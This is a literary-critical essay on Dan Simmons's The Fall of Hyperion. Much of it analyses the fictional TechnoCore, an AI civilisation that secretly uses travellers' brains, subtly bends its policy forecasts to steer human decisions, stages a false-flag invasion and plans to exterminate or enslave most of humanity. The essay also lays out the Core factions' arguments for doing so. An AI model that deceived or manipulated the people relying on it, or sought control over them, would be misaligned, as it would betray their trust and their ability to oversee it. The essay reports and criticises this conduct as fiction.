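# The TechnoCore's Betrayal and Gladstone's Choice in Dan Simmons's The Fall of Hyperion

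## The Hegemony and the TechnoCore before the revelation

*The Fall of Hyperion* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Dan Simmons. Doubleday published it in March 1990 as the second half of a story begun the year before in *Hyperion*. The books are set many centuries from now, when humanity has settled about two hundred planets. It relies for travel, information and most of its political advice on the TechnoCore, a civilisation of artificial intelligences that broke away from human control but remained an ally. In the second book Meina Gladstone, who heads the human government, learns that the Core lives inside the travel network, computes with the brains of the people who use it and has been steering human policy towards war. She destroys the network, although whole worlds depend on it. Before these events, most people in the story regarded the arrangement with the Core as a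 success.

### The book and its narrator

In the introduction to a later story, "Orphans of the Helix", Simmons described the two Hyperion books as a single long tale, divided into separate volumes because of "the realities of publishing". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Simmons, Dan*, also describes them as one long novel in two parts. The first part follows the plan of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, with a group of pilgrims telling their stories as they travel together. Much of what a reader of the second part knows about the Core comes from the pilgrims' stories. Both titles come from poems that John Keats left unfinished, about a race of gods losing its place to a newer one.

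*Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* both won the Locus Award. *Hyperion* also won the Hugo Award, and *The Fall of Hyperion* won the British Science Fiction Association Award and was nominated for the Hugo and the Nebula. Simmons was a schoolteacher before becoming a full-time novelist, and the family obituary at Dignity Memorial traces the books to a serial he told his pupils every day after lunch throughout the school year. He died on 21 February 2026, aged 77, according to Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026).

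The narrator of the second book calls himself Joseph Severn. He is a cybrid, an artificial intelligence in a human body grown to order. The Core modelled his personality on Keats, and he takes his name from the friend who nursed the real Keats through his last illness in Rome. When Severn sleeps, he dreams what is happening to the pilgrims on the distant planet Hyperion. He reports the dreams to Gladstone, who has given him a place on her staff. The novel's two strands are what Severn sees in her offices and war councils and what he dreams.

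Severn is the second Keats that the Core made. The first, Johnny, appears in *Hyperion* as the client and then the lover of Brawne Lamia, a private detective who becomes one of the pilgrims. Johnny's body dies, but Lamia carries his stored personality in an implant in her skull, and Severn's dreams most likely come through it. The dreams give Gladstone news from Hyperion as it happens, but they also put her in the odd position of having a product of the Core as her best informant. The reader is in the same position, because Severn narrates this story of the Core's treachery.

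### What the Core supplied

Citizens learned a reassuring history. A runaway black hole had destroyed Old Earth in an accident called the Big Mistake, and humanity had moved to the stars under a common government, the Hegemony. The artificial intelligences had seceded peacefully from their makers and had continued to supply humanity with technology and advice, now as partners rather than property.

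The TechnoCore's greatest gift to humanity was the farcaster, a portal through which a person steps instantly from one world to another. These portals join the worlds of the WorldWeb, or Web. Travelling by farcaster spared people the time-debt of the Hawking drive, a faster-than-light starship engine developed by human scientists. Weeks or months pass aboard a ship using the drive while years pass at home. The pilgrim known only as the Consul tells a story about the effects of time-debt. His grandfather Merin served on a ship whose crew was building a farcaster for an ocean world, Maui-Covenant, and fell in love there with a woman named Siri. On every return he was a little older and she was much older, and on the eighth he found that she had died of old age.

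As Merin's ship shows, human crews could carry a portal to a new world and put it up, but they did not understand the device. Ummon, one of the Core's intelligences, tells Lamia late in the second book that the Core gave humanity "devices you could neither build nor understand". *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*, Auramo's 2013 master's thesis at the University of Turku, quotes the line from pages 699–700 of the 2004 Gollancz omnibus of both novels. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Fall of Hyperion*, described the Web as a travel system that artificial intelligences both created and operate. Without the Core, then, the Hegemony could neither add a portal nor repair one that failed.

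The second service was the datasphere, the information network that citizens consulted all day. Many reached it through an implant in the nervous system, so looking something up took hardly more effort than remembering it. The Hegemony's electronic assembly, the All Thing, ran on the same network and let citizens follow and take part in public business from wherever they were.

The Core's advisers also forecast for the government how a policy, an election or a war was likely to turn out, and its envoy, Councilor Albedo, took part in Gladstone's deliberations. This was the least visible of the three services and perhaps the most intimate, because the government relied on the forecasts to make its decisions. An adviser with plans of its own could influence those decisions by slightly altering its forecasts, without giving any orders.

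Nobody knew where the Core was. Humans met its members through envoys, through cybrids and in the simulated spaces of the datasphere, but none of these revealed where the machines ran. The Hegemony had entrusted its transport to a foreign power that it could not inspect, guard or threaten in a dispute. While the portals worked and the advice was good, few people had reason to dwell on this.

The Hegemony's unease about artificial minds focused on those in human form. Early in the second book (page 364 of the omnibus), Gladstone's aide Leigh Hunt asks Severn whether he knows why people are wary of cybrids. Severn blames "the Frankenstein monster syndrome", the fear of anything in human form that is not completely human, and supposes that the same fear lay behind the law against androids. Auramo takes the exchange as evidence that fear of artificial intelligence had already shaped the Hegemony's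 laws. It had, but the laws dealt with machines that looked like people, and a citizen who feared cybrids could still travel through farcasters that the Core ran.

### A house on thirty-six worlds

Martin Silenus's house gives the clearest picture of what the Web did to daily life. Silenus, one of the pilgrims, is a poet who has lived for centuries on life-extending treatments. He once made a fortune from his verse and spent some of it on a home with 38 rooms on 36 worlds (pages 142–143 of the omnibus). Instead of doors, the rooms had arched entrances that were farcasters, most of them open and a few with privacy curtains. The bedroom rocked in the boughs of a three-hundred-metre tree on God's Grove, a forest planet, and led to a solarium on the salt flats of Hebron. The guest bathroom was a raft without walls on the violet sea of Mare Infinitus.

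Auramo reads the passage as technology tearing private life apart. That fairly describes the owner's situation once the portals close, but Silenus remembers the house with relish and enjoys the architect's jokes, among them a staircase that leads down to the tower room. The design suggests confidence in the portals, since the lavatory is on another planet and would be out of reach if they failed. Only the rich could afford to live like this, but ordinary families relied on the network just as heavily, with a parent at work on one world and the children at school on another, all expecting to be home by evening.

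Counts of the worlds differ, mainly because some cover only the Web and others cover the whole Hegemony. In the novel's opening lines, which BingeBooks offers as a sample, Severn speaks of parties on "more than a hundred and fifty worlds in the Web". The figure of about two hundred also includes the Hegemony's thinly settled planets that have no farcaster. In Silenus's tale, his editor, Tyrena Wingreen-Feif, puts the population at more than a hundred billion, but that conversation took place long before the war, so the number gives only the order of magnitude.

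The bargain had victims before anyone discovered what the Core had done to humanity, and humans were partly responsible for them. Merin blew up the portal on Maui-Covenant because he came to see that it would open the planet to colonisation and ruin it. The Hegemony crushed the revolt that followed. Merin's grandson, the Consul, spent a career serving the Hegemony while waiting for a chance at revenge. He tells the other pilgrims (pages 337–338) that any native species that seriously competed with human intelligence was extinct before the first farcaster opened in its system, and he calls this a deliberate policy. The Consul has every motive to make the Hegemony look bad, but he is also confessing to his own part in the killing.

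### The Ousters and the planet Hyperion

The Ousters were a branch of humanity that had left the Hegemony's sphere and did without the Core. They lived in habitats between the stars and had altered their own bodies to suit space, whereas the Hegemony preferred to alter planets to suit people. Most citizens of the Web saw them as barbarians and a military threat. The Consul describes them as the only human group at large among the stars that the Core did not dominate (page 340), and adds that the Hegemony meant to exterminate them next. Their existence showed that civilisation away from Old Earth did not have to depend on the Core's machines, though few people in the Web knew enough about them to see this.

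When the second book opens, the Ousters are invading Hyperion, a remote colony outside the Web, and the Hegemony is sending a fleet to hold it. Severn says in his first sentence that the fleet left on "the last day of life as we knew it", so the reader knows that the expedition will end badly for the Web, though not how.

Hyperion has little to offer as a colony, but it matters because of the Time Tombs, structures that move backwards through time from the future and are now about to open. The Shrike, a lethal creature of steel and thorns that can slow or bypass time, haunts the Tombs, and a church worships it. Seven pilgrims have gone there to petition it, on what everyone expects to be the last pilgrimage before the war reaches Hyperion.

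Hyperion matters to Gladstone because the Core cannot predict it. According to Auramo, the course of the coming war is completely predictable except for one unknown variable, Hyperion. The thesis attributes this warning to the All Thing, which it calls the supreme artificial intelligence. That looks like a slip, since the All Thing is the human assembly and the forecasts come from the Core's advisers. Forecasters infer the future from the present, but objects and at least one monster arrive on Hyperion from the future, and no amount of data about the present will show what they are about to do.

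### What Gladstone suspected

Gladstone's conduct at the start of the war suggests that she does not trust her advisers. She has better forecasts than any earlier human government, yet she stakes a great deal on Hyperion, the one place they do not cover. In the prologue to *Hyperion*, she tells the Consul that the fate of the Hegemony may depend on uncovering the secrets of the Tombs. She backs a pilgrimage there and takes on a cybrid who can dream what the pilgrims find, whereas a leader content with Albedo's guidance might have sealed off the unpredictable planet or given it up.

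The bluntest remarks that Auramo quotes from Gladstone come somewhat later, but still well before she learns where the Core is. Just under a third of the way through the novel (page 479), she speaks of "the inertia forced upon us by the Core" and of humanity's "fatal attraction to the toys granted us by our own creations". Near the midpoint (page 559), she calls the machines' hold on human life "the foulest and most soul-destroying tyranny" in history.

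The earlier complaint would hold even if the Core were honest and meant well. Its clients could still have become idle, and a people that has stopped inventing things and making its own judgements has lost something. Gladstone therefore has a reason to want humanity out of the arrangement before she has any evidence of a plot, and whether or not one exists. That reason would hardly justify cutting a hundred billion people off from one another overnight. To justify that, she would need to know what the Core intended and where it could be hurt, and she knows neither when the fleet leaves for Hyperion.

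## What the TechnoCore was doing, and its own reasons

Gladstone learns what the Core is doing piecemeal over a few days of war, often from people who cannot speak to her in person. The Core has steered the Hegemony since its founding and is staging much of the present war. Real Ousters are fighting at Hyperion, but the fleets burning worlds inside the Web belong to the Core.

### Home, brains and war

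The Core's home turns out to be in the connections between portals, which travellers cross too quickly to notice, rather than on a planet. HiLobrow's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* places only a hostile faction there, but Krekeler's scene-by-scene summary places the whole Core there, which would include members who wish humanity no harm. Whenever a crew like Merin's carried a portal to a new world, it also enlarged the Core's territory.

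Severn learns that the Core draws on people's minds while they are inside the farcaster portals. On that account, a traveller needs no datasphere implant to contribute, and a citizen who uses one at home all day contributes nothing, even though the implant already joins a brain to a machine. The Core seems to borrow processing power without reading thoughts, since it does not stop Gladstone when she takes two of her commanders through a farcaster to discuss destroying the network.

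Gladstone speaks only of the Core's "computing needs" (page 724 of the omnibus), but the project that dominates the Core's politics is the Ultimate Intelligence, a godlike mind meant to know everything. Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide to the first novel, says the Core can already predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to two hundred years ahead. The Core is tormented by what it cannot predict, above all Hyperion, and Ummon explains that its future god cannot rule where such an unknown persists. The Core most plausibly uses the brains for this project, though it may well use them for other work too.

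The TechnoCore began steering human affairs before the Web existed. In his tale, the Consul says that the death of Old Earth, which schoolbooks call an accident, was planned by "elements of the TechnoCore" and human partners in the young Hegemony government (page 340). In a later, smaller intervention, elements of the Core killed Brawne Lamia's father, a senator, over his efforts to bring Hyperion into the equation. The Consul also believes that the AI advisers, the Senate and the Shrike Church chose the seven pilgrims between them, and Father Paul Duré, a Jesuit priest, replies that a single intelligence, the Core, guided all three.

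The staged war depends on a real one at Hyperion, which the Ousters do attack. The battle goes badly enough that an admiral asks for two hundred more ships. Gladstone agrees, which brings the Hegemony's commitment there to about two thirds of its fleet. Then what look like Ouster fleets, called Swarms, attack the Web at a dozen points while most of its defenders are elsewhere. The Core did not have to order the Hegemony to strip its own defences, because the Hegemony's officers did so for sound military reasons, based on false information about where the danger lay.

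### How the truth reached Gladstone

Ummon, a teacher and leader among the machines, is the first to explain what the Core is doing. He speaks in riddles modelled on those of Zen masters. After the Shrike leaves Lamia unconscious with a cable in her skull, her mind travels with Johnny's stored personality into the depths of the Core's information space, where they find Ummon. He describes a war in the far future between the Core's Ultimate Intelligence and a second one that arose from humanity. One of the human god's three parts, Empathy, has fled back in time and hidden in human form, and the machine god sent the Shrike to find it.

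Ummon also says that his own faction had offered Gladstone a choice between certain extermination and the gamble of Hyperion, which would bring slaughter but might break the deadlock. This warning from inside the Core helps explain why she staked so much on that planet, but it didn't reveal where the Core was or give her a way to prove anything against it. Ummon is also an uncomfortable source to rely on, since he admits to having had Johnny's body killed and ends the conversation by destroying what is left of Johnny. Lamia cannot report any of this, but Severn, asleep in a library on another world, dreams the scene.

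Duré follows a light into one of the Time Tombs and finds himself in Hyperion's underground labyrinth, facing what he takes for a living crowd. As he gets closer, he sees that they are corpses, hundreds of thousands of them, packed so tightly that many are still upright (page 603). The Shrike then pushes him through a series of portals to the planet Pacem, where he tells Severn what he saw. His evidence is limited because he is a single witness guided by the Shrike, the future he describes may never happen, and the bodies do not show who put them there. His story becomes alarming when Albedo suggests moving billions of people into the labyrinths for their own protection.

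Severn and Hunt leave at once to warn Gladstone. They step into a farcaster for Government House and come out on a copy of Old Earth. At a state dinner, Severn had asked Albedo about a rumour that the Core was building one, and the envoy had answered with a joke at Severn's expense. Severn and Hunt now know that the rumour was true and that the Core can send a traveller wherever it likes. But they cannot tell Gladstone, who is meanwhile asking Albedo where the Core keeps its hardware.

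When Gladstone sends the Consul to negotiate with the Ousters, their spokesman, Freeman Ghenga, tells him that they want only Hyperion and did not attack Heaven's Gate or God's Grove, two Web worlds that the invaders have burned. Ghenga says the other Swarms are where the Hegemony had always believed them to be. Theo Lane, the Hegemony's governor on Hyperion, who has gone with the Consul, relays the message to Gladstone. The denial by itself proves little, since the Ousters would also deny the attacks if they were guilty. The claim about the Swarms is more useful because a ship could in principle check it.

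The best evidence comes from Admiral William Lee, who sends Gladstone a recording of an examination of a supposed Ouster from the invading fleet. The body consumes itself on the table, as dead cybrids do. This matches the Ousters' account, and neither they nor Ummon had any part in producing the recording. It shows only one body, but an Ouster crew has no obvious reason to carry a body made by the Core. Together with Ghenga's denial, the recording makes a strong case that the Core is attacking the Web.

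Gladstone learns where to strike back from Severn, who is dying of tuberculosis on the false Earth, in a copy of the room where Keats died. His mind reaches Ummon, who this time reveals where the Core lives and how it uses travellers' brains. After his death, Severn passes this to Gladstone in a dream. She already knew that his dreams could carry news from Hyperion, so relying on a dream was less unreasonable than it sounds. However, all her information about the Core's location and its use of brains originally comes from Ummon.

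Ummon reveals the location of his own home to its enemies, which a liar would seldom do. But in the same conversation he tells Severn that Severn is the vessel meant for Empathy, and Severn concludes that this is wrong. A speculative page on the fan site TV Tropes says the later novels expose Ummon as a habitual liar who manipulated the protagonists. Gladstone has to decide without confirmation, but later events support at least Ummon's claim about the location. Once the portals are gone, the invading ships are empty and the attack stops.

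### Stables, Volatiles and Ultimates

Ummon could betray the Core because it was divided. His faction, the Stables, wants to go on living alongside humanity. They can argue that the arrangement has lasted for centuries and has given each side something it could not make for itself, and that nobody can undo an extermination. They are also afraid for themselves. Ummon expects the Ultimate Intelligence, if it is ever born, to feed on his data and energy until nothing of him remains. The Stables and humanity share an enemy, but they are hardly friends. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, says the Stables designed the Keats cybrids as a trap for Empathy, and Ummon kills Johnny without much regret.

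The Volatiles want humanity gone. Their simplest argument is that the Core has outgrown its makers and no longer needs them. They could also argue from safety, because the Hegemony exterminates intelligent rivals, and a machine civilisation is the most serious rival it has met. Ummon's remarks support a third argument, that living off human minds has damaged the Core, so separating completely from humanity would be good for the machines even if humans posed no threat.

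Sources disagree about the Ultimates. Webb describes them as "prepared to make way for a negotiated new order", while Shmoop says they are indifferent to humans. TV Tropes sums up the three factions' positions as "spare", "kill" and "don't kill right now", the last of which would be the Ultimates' position. In the novel, Gladstone says the Volatiles and the Ultimates together will "keep a few million slaves penned underground" and use the slaves' synapses (page 724).

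Gladstone's version should carry the most weight, though she learned of the plan through Severn from Ummon, who belongs to a rival faction. It is also easier to reconcile with the others than it seems. The Ultimates will give up anything for the Ultimate Intelligence. They are ready to make way, but only for this god, which would replace the existing machines as well as the humans. Nothing in Gladstone's account suggests that they would negotiate with humanity, and the offers Albedo brings her are part of the deception. They will keep some humans while the project still needs human brains, but they have no reason to care how those people live.

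The Ultimates' position is austere but consistent. An Ultimate might argue that if a far greater mind is possible, humans and present-day machines are both stages on the way to it, and neither has a right to block it. The Ultimates ask humanity to accept a fate that they also accept for themselves, but humanity has not agreed to it.

Rough arithmetic suggests that Gladstone's figure of a few million slaves would be enough to replace the whole Web, so the Core could lose nearly all of humanity and still have the computing power it wanted. Three million captives whose brains ran day and night would supply as much thinking time as a hundred billion travellers who each gave about two and a half seconds a day. Ordinary travellers probably give less than that, since farcasting is instantaneous.

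### Beads, blankets and the parasite

Ummon gives his frankest account of the Core's relationship with humanity on pages 699–700. He compares the Core's technology to the goods that white settlers gave the Sioux: rifles, horses, blankets, knives and beads. He says humans "embraced us and lost [themselves]". Auramo places this speech in Ummon's meeting with Lamia, but that meeting comes before Duré tells his story on page 603, so the listener here is almost certainly Severn.

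The comparison covers two kinds of harm. A rifle does what the buyer expects, but a people who rely on rifles they cannot make will depend on whoever sells them. This harm requires no deceit, and it is the kind Gladstone describes in her early complaints about inertia and toys. Ummon then mentions blankets infected with smallpox, which look like any others and keep their owners warm, so the people who accept them cannot see the danger. The farcaster does both kinds of harm. Its users depend on excellent transport that they cannot build, and it also takes something from them that they never agreed to give.

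Ummon then applies the comparison to his own side. Like the man who handed out the blankets and the slave owner on his plantation, he says, "we lost ourselves". He seems to mean that the Core has also become dependent. It broke away from humanity to be free, yet it lives in a network that humans carried from star to star and does part of its thinking with their brains, much as a planter lives on work he can no longer do for himself. Marszalski (2015), in *Humanity's Transhuman Future and the Ethics of the Other*, considers the Core's motives "beyond anything that might be called ethics". That fits Albedo well enough, but Ummon judges his own kind by a moral standard and concludes that it falls short. The analogy leaves out a large difference, since humans created the Core but the Sioux did not create the settlers.

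Ummon reports that the Volatiles call humankind the parasite. A leader of the Templars, the religious order that tends the forests of God's Grove, is less sure. He asks Duré which side is the parasite on the other, and says that neither "can now tell" (page 658). He calls the union of humanity and the Core evil and, worse, an evolutionary dead end. His own order has also misjudged an alliance, trusting a supposed Ouster promise to spare God's Grove, which is about to burn.

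A biologist might answer him by asking which partner could live without the other. Many citizens of the Web, including those who get their food by farcaster, would die if the Core's services stopped, but humanity would survive, as the Ousters show by living without the Core. The Core would find separation harder. Even under the plan to get rid of humanity, it would keep a few million people alive for their synapses, whereas a host would not need to keep part of a parasite it had removed. By this test the Volatiles have the relationship backwards, and the Core is the parasite.

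### Why the fraud worked

The fraud lasted because the Core also provided real services. The portals took people where they wanted to go, and the forecasts usually came true. This record was excellent cover, because a government whose advisers have been right for generations will not suspect malice when they are wrong once. The Core could also blame a surprise invasion on Hyperion, the one variable it had always admitted it could not predict.

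The TechnoCore supplied the warnings, the forecasts and much of the means of checking them. In *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, Otero i Besolí (2024) describes a Hegemony that depended on the Core's counsel "in all matters", with the Core present in citizens' heads, houses and transport. A sceptical official seeking a second opinion would probably have looked in the datasphere.

The choice of the Ousters as the enemy also helped. In a passage that Marszalski quotes, the Consul says that the Ousters "no longer appear to be motivated by human logic". People who believe that will not ask what an enemy gains by burning a forest world, or why it refuses to negotiate when it is winning. The Ousters said they aimed to spread human life into every environment while treating the life already there as sacred. Anyone in the Hegemony who had taken that seriously would have found the destruction of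 God's Grove very odd, but after centuries of hostility few people were inclined to.

The TechnoCore could hide all this because no one in the Hegemony understood how the farcaster worked. An engineer who did might have noticed that something was living in it, or that a traveller's brain was active during the crossing. Lee's examiners, by contrast, could expose the false Ousters because they knew how to dissect a corpse.

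## Gladstone's decision to destroy the farcasters

While the false Ouster fleets are burning worlds inside the Web, Councilor Albedo offers Gladstone help. The Core has a far larger version of the deathwand, a sidearm carried by Hegemony officers. According to SuperSummary's plot summary of *The Fall of Hyperion*, the device kills every human being within three light-years. It would kill the Ousters, who are human, but also the citizens it was meant to defend. Albedo therefore also proposes that the Core move billions of people to the labyrinthine worlds, nine planets with ancient tunnel systems where they can shelter.

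Krekeler reports that Gladstone is interested, and she has reason to be, given what she knows at that point. The invaders are winning, and the device could end the war immediately. The offer looks very different once she learns that the ships attacking the Web carry no real Ousters. The weapon would kill Hegemony citizens there and hardly anyone else. The Ousters it could reach are at Hyperion, and they belong to the one branch of humanity that lives without the Core. Everyone who had obeyed the evacuation order would be in a tunnel the Core had chosen for them.

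In his last dream-message, Severn explains what the tunnels are for. The Core plans to keep its captives alive with cruciforms, cross-shaped parasites that resurrect their hosts after death. The process leaves the host mentally disabled, as Auramo describes in connection with Father Duré's story. The Core could use a captive's brain indefinitely while the captive's mind gradually deteriorated.

### Fighting on

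Gladstone could refuse the device and carry on the war with the network intact, and for a while she does. Early in the invasion, Admiral Lee persuades her to give up nine threatened worlds, blow up the equipment that connects their systems to the Web, and then attack the second wave of invaders before it reaches inhabited space. Lee sends Gladstone his recording of the false Ouster before the invaders destroy his task force.

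The recording also shows why this strategy can't succeed. The Hegemony's military moves its ships by farcaster, so a fleet sent against the Core would have to travel through the Core's territory. The Core has already delivered Severn and Hunt to the wrong planet, so it could presumably misdirect a squadron too.

Lee's plan shows that humans can destroy the farcaster network, even though they can't build one. More than 73 million portals depend on just 263 singularity containment spheres, and the Hegemony's ships can destroy a sphere. Gladstone's third choice is to destroy the spheres for every world, as she has already ordered for nine.

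### The price of being wrong

People depend on the farcasters for food, work and family life, but the stronger argument for keeping them is that Gladstone could be mistaken. If the Core lives somewhere else and the invasion continues, she will have stranded her own fleet in the middle of a war and left each world to face the enemy alone, with no way to send help or evacuate refugees. She can't reverse the order, because only the Core can make a farcaster. She is risking all this on a location that came to her in a dream. Even if the dream is true, the Stables live in the network too, so she will be attacking the machines that wanted peace along with those that didn't.

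Gladstone answers that the network is already lost. "The Core has no more use for the Web", she says on page 724 of the omnibus, in the speech in which she later mentions the "few million slaves". If she is right, her citizens will soon lose the farcasters whatever she does, and nearly all of those citizens will die.

If "a few million" means three million and the population is a hundred billion, the Core would keep three people in every 100,000, or thirty in a city of a million. Krekeler puts the population at 150 billion, which lowers the proportion to two in 100,000. On either figure, the Core's plan would kill nearly all of humanity, and the survivors would be wearing cruciforms.

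That loss is so large that Gladstone could reasonably give the order while thinking it quite likely that her informant was lying. Suppose that destroying the network would kill one person in ten. Suppose also that keeping it would kill almost everyone if she is right about the Core and nobody if she is wrong, which is a generous assumption in favor of keeping it. Counting lives alone, she should destroy it if she thinks there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that she is right. If destroying it in error would instead kill half of humanity, because the invaders would pick off the isolated worlds, the threshold rises to a little over one in three. These death rates are invented, since the novel gives no total for the dead.

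### How the network fell

Gladstone first takes General Morpurgo, one of her senior commanders, to an uninhabited planet, where she shows him Lee's recording and plays Theo Lane's message from the Ousters. She has already decided to set off the Core's device somewhere it will hurt nobody, but she tells Morpurgo that she must sleep before she can give him the details. Severn's dream comes to her that night.

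Next, Gladstone takes Morpurgo and Admiral Singh to another world and tells them everything. Singh draws a pistol and calls her mad. Morpurgo kills him with a deathwand and says he will issue the deployment orders. When Gladstone laments that she is acting on a dream, Morpurgo replies, in Krekeler's account, that "sometimes, dreams are all that separate us from the machines."

Officially, the Hegemony still plans to use the device in a demonstration against the Ousters, and Gladstone's war council has warned Hyperion that it has three hours to evacuate or take cover in its labyrinth. A warship, the *Stephen Hawking*, enters a farcaster as if to deliver the weapon, with Morpurgo, his son and three others on board. The device goes off at the instant the ship is between portals, killing all five. The summaries agree on where the device goes off but differ slightly on how. Krekeler says that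 the ship detonates it, while SuperSummary says that the ship's deliberate destruction sets it off.

Nobody ever finds out what the explosion did to the Core. The weapon was designed to kill human beings and may not have harmed machines, though it might have disrupted whatever the Core was doing with human brains at that moment. The clearest result was that it spared nearly five million colonists and an entire Ouster Swarm at Hyperion, who would otherwise have been within range.

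Meanwhile, Gladstone tells the whole Web that the Core is the enemy, explains where it lives and announces that the portals are about to close. The fleet then destroys all 263 spheres.

### The cost

Some people were stepping through a portal when it closed. Krekeler says that thousands died or lost limbs this way, whereas SuperSummary says that millions died in transit. The higher figure is conceivable. If a hundred billion people each used a portal four times a day and took half a second to step through, about 2.3 million would be partway through at any moment. The number would be lower if many had stopped to listen to the speech.

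For most families the damage was separation. A parent who had commuted from Deneb Vier to Renaissance V that morning, expecting to get home an hour late, was now eleven years away, assuming they could get a seat on a starship (page 749). Because of time-debt, the parent might come home hardly older to find that a child of six was now seventeen. Relatives in a rich family's house built across several planets looked up at one another through the open portals, blinked, and were light-years apart (page 749).

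In her HiLobrow essay on the novels, Deb Chachra compares the closure with the halt to air travel in March 2020, when the people closest to her were scattered across the world and for fifteen months she saw them only on a screen. Citizens of the Web didn't have even that contact, because the datasphere collapsed together with the portals. The fatline, the Hegemony's faster-than-light message system, failed soon afterwards, so stranded parents couldn't tell their families they were alive.

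The sudden loss of data drove hundreds of thousands of people insane. Millions more died in homes that had no exit except a farcaster. Worlds that had bought their food through the portals had to live on their stores until they could grow their own, and economies collapsed. There were riots and outbreaks of disease, though some worlds celebrated. Hundreds of warships were weeks or months from the nearest port, so many of the crews who carried out the order had exiled themselves.

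On Tau Ceti Center, the capital, survivors looked for someone to blame. SuperSummary describes Gladstone walking out alone to face a mob of millions, who killed her.

### Whether she knew enough

Gladstone had only Ummon's word for where the Core was located, but she had much stronger evidence that it was behind the attack on the Web.

Gladstone also may not have been fully open-minded. Krekeler says that the night before Gladstone learned of the invasion of the Web, she already knew she would betray its 150 billion people, and believed that this would save humanity. She had also disliked the Core's hold on human life for years. She was probably inclined to believe a dream that showed her where to strike.

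Her best reply is that she didn't rely on the dream to judge the Core's intentions. An ally that had just been caught faking an enemy was asking her to put billions of people underground on planets it had chosen, and to set off a weapon that killed only humans. Even a leader with no prejudice would have been alarmed. She needed the dream only to identify the target, and by the reckoning above she could act on it without being sure. The evidence would not have been enough to convict anyone in court, but it was probably enough to act on, since waiting was also likely to be fatal.

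### Whether she could have given warning

A slow withdrawal from the farcasters would have spared most of the dead. Worlds could have stocked food, families could have chosen where to live, and engineers could have built more starships. But any such plan would have depended on the network, which the Core ran. The Core would have known of the plan as soon as the public did, and it could have closed the portals, trapped people in transit or moved itself to safety. Destroying the spheres one at a time would have given it the same chance, so Gladstone had to destroy all 263 at once.

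This reply rules out an honest warning, but Gladstone could still have used a pretext. The Web was under invasion, so the government could have told everyone to go home and stay there without giving a reason. The Core was already expecting huge movements of people, since it had proposed them. A curfew of even a few hours would have put most parents on the same planet as their children, yet the novel's commuters have gone to work "as usual". Gladstone may have feared that any unusual order would make the Core suspicious, or she may simply have run out of time, with a three-hour countdown running at Hyperion. A curfew wouldn't have prevented hunger, but the separation of families looks like the most avoidable harm done that day.

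### Whether she could decide for everyone

Three people discussed the decision before Gladstone announced it, and one of them killed the only objector. The All Thing could have put the question to citizens in minutes, but it ran on the datasphere, so the Core would have learned of the plan.

Most people accept that a government at war may hide an operation from the public if the enemy would otherwise hear of it. They accept it less easily when the operation is aimed at the public's own homes. Gladstone could add that nobody had consented to the existing arrangement either, since travellers never agreed to let the Core use their brains. That is a good argument against the Core, but it doesn't mean the public consented to her decision.

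Not everyone wanted the farcaster network. After Maui-Covenant's revolt failed, tourists and extractive industry overran its islands. For people there, the Fall undid a connection that the Hegemony had forced on them. A Web-wide vote would have let other worlds decide for them again.

Simmons's own remarks make Gladstone's decision harder to defend. Speaking of religion and power in BookPage's interview *World-class maker of worlds* (1997), he said that people are "almost always corrupted by the control they wield over other human beings". He also agreed with the interviewer that one of the great forces in the series is the freedom to choose one's own fate. Gladstone took that choice away from a hundred billion people, as the Core had been doing for centuries. Unlike the Core, she told them what she was doing and why, and then went out to face them. Her death was a kind of accountability,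 but a poor one, because a crowd in the first hours of a catastrophe was in no position to judge whether she had been right.

### Whether it worked

At the end of the second book, the answer seems to be yes, since the invasion stops. Webb writes that the TechnoCore "is destroyed" along with the farcasters, which fairly describes what the characters believe at that point.

The later novels show that they were wrong. *Endymion* (1996) opens 274 years after the Fall. The Catholic Church now governs most of the former Hegemony through a state called the Pax, and its authority rests on resurrection, which it offers to anyone who will wear a cruciform. *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) reveals that the Core supplies the cruciforms and is the Church's secret partner. As with the farcasters, the Core provides a service that people badly want and hides what it gets in return.

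These books also correct what Ummon told Severn. The Core outlived all 263 spheres, so the network can't have been its only home, and the later story treats that location as a belief of Gladstone's time. The end of the invasion is weak proof that the Core lived there, since the ships would also have stopped if the Core had only been controlling them through the network. The Core also didn't need travellers to use human brains, since a cruciform stays on its wearer's body day and night, and the Core murders people when it wants more neural processing power. According to SuperSummary, Ummon says that the Stables moved the real Old Earth to the Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own, but Aenea, Brawne Lamia's daughter and the heroine of the later books, says that an unknown power moved it, not the Core.

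Simmons had prepared readers for this. In Locus' *Dan Simmons* (1997), an interview excerpt published a few months before the last book, he admitted that revealing in a sequel that earlier narrators were unreliable can be "a dirty trick". He had already done it once, in *The Fall of Hyperion*, and said he would do more of it in *The Rise of Endymion*, which he hoped would give "a clear perspective on what was going on in the preceding three books".

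The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes further and says that the destruction of the network "turns out to have been a gimmick". This is partly fair as a criticism of the series' plot, because the destruction resolved much less than it first seemed to, but it is too harsh on Gladstone. She failed to destroy the Core, and her successors came to depend on it again. But the fleets stopped burning worlds, nobody marched into the labyrinths, and nearly three centuries later humanity was still numerous enough to fight the Core again.

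The later struggle also differs in how it treats consent. Aenea offers her followers a communion that stops a cruciform from taking hold, and people accept it individually. The communion also gives them access to the Void Which Binds, the medium through which the farcasters had always worked. Aenea can already travel through it between stars without a portal.

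## What critics and readers take the story to say about AI

Humanity survives *The Fall of Hyperion* by destroying a network that its machines built, so the book can easily be read as a warning against building such machines at all. Auramo largely reads it this way. Other critics focus more on the people who used the machines, and some doubt that the book opposes machines.

### The Web as a failed utopia

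Auramo calls the Web a "dystopian utopia". People live for centuries, travel anywhere in a step and look up whatever they like, with none of the open misery of George Orwell's *1984*, but Auramo says they have stopped developing because life is so easy. In Auramo's reading, the theme of the novels is that building thinking machines can only end in humanity's decline and ruin.

The Consul gives good support for the first half of this when he says (page 340 of the omnibus) that the Ousters have evolved, while the Web lives on "pale reflections of Old Earth life". Auramo's explanation of the decline is less convincing. Auramo borrows the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that societies without competition stagnate, and supposes that the Hegemony had achieved peace for all mankind. But the Hegemony still had rivals. It had crushed a revolt on Maui-Covenant and treated the Ousters as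 a military threat.

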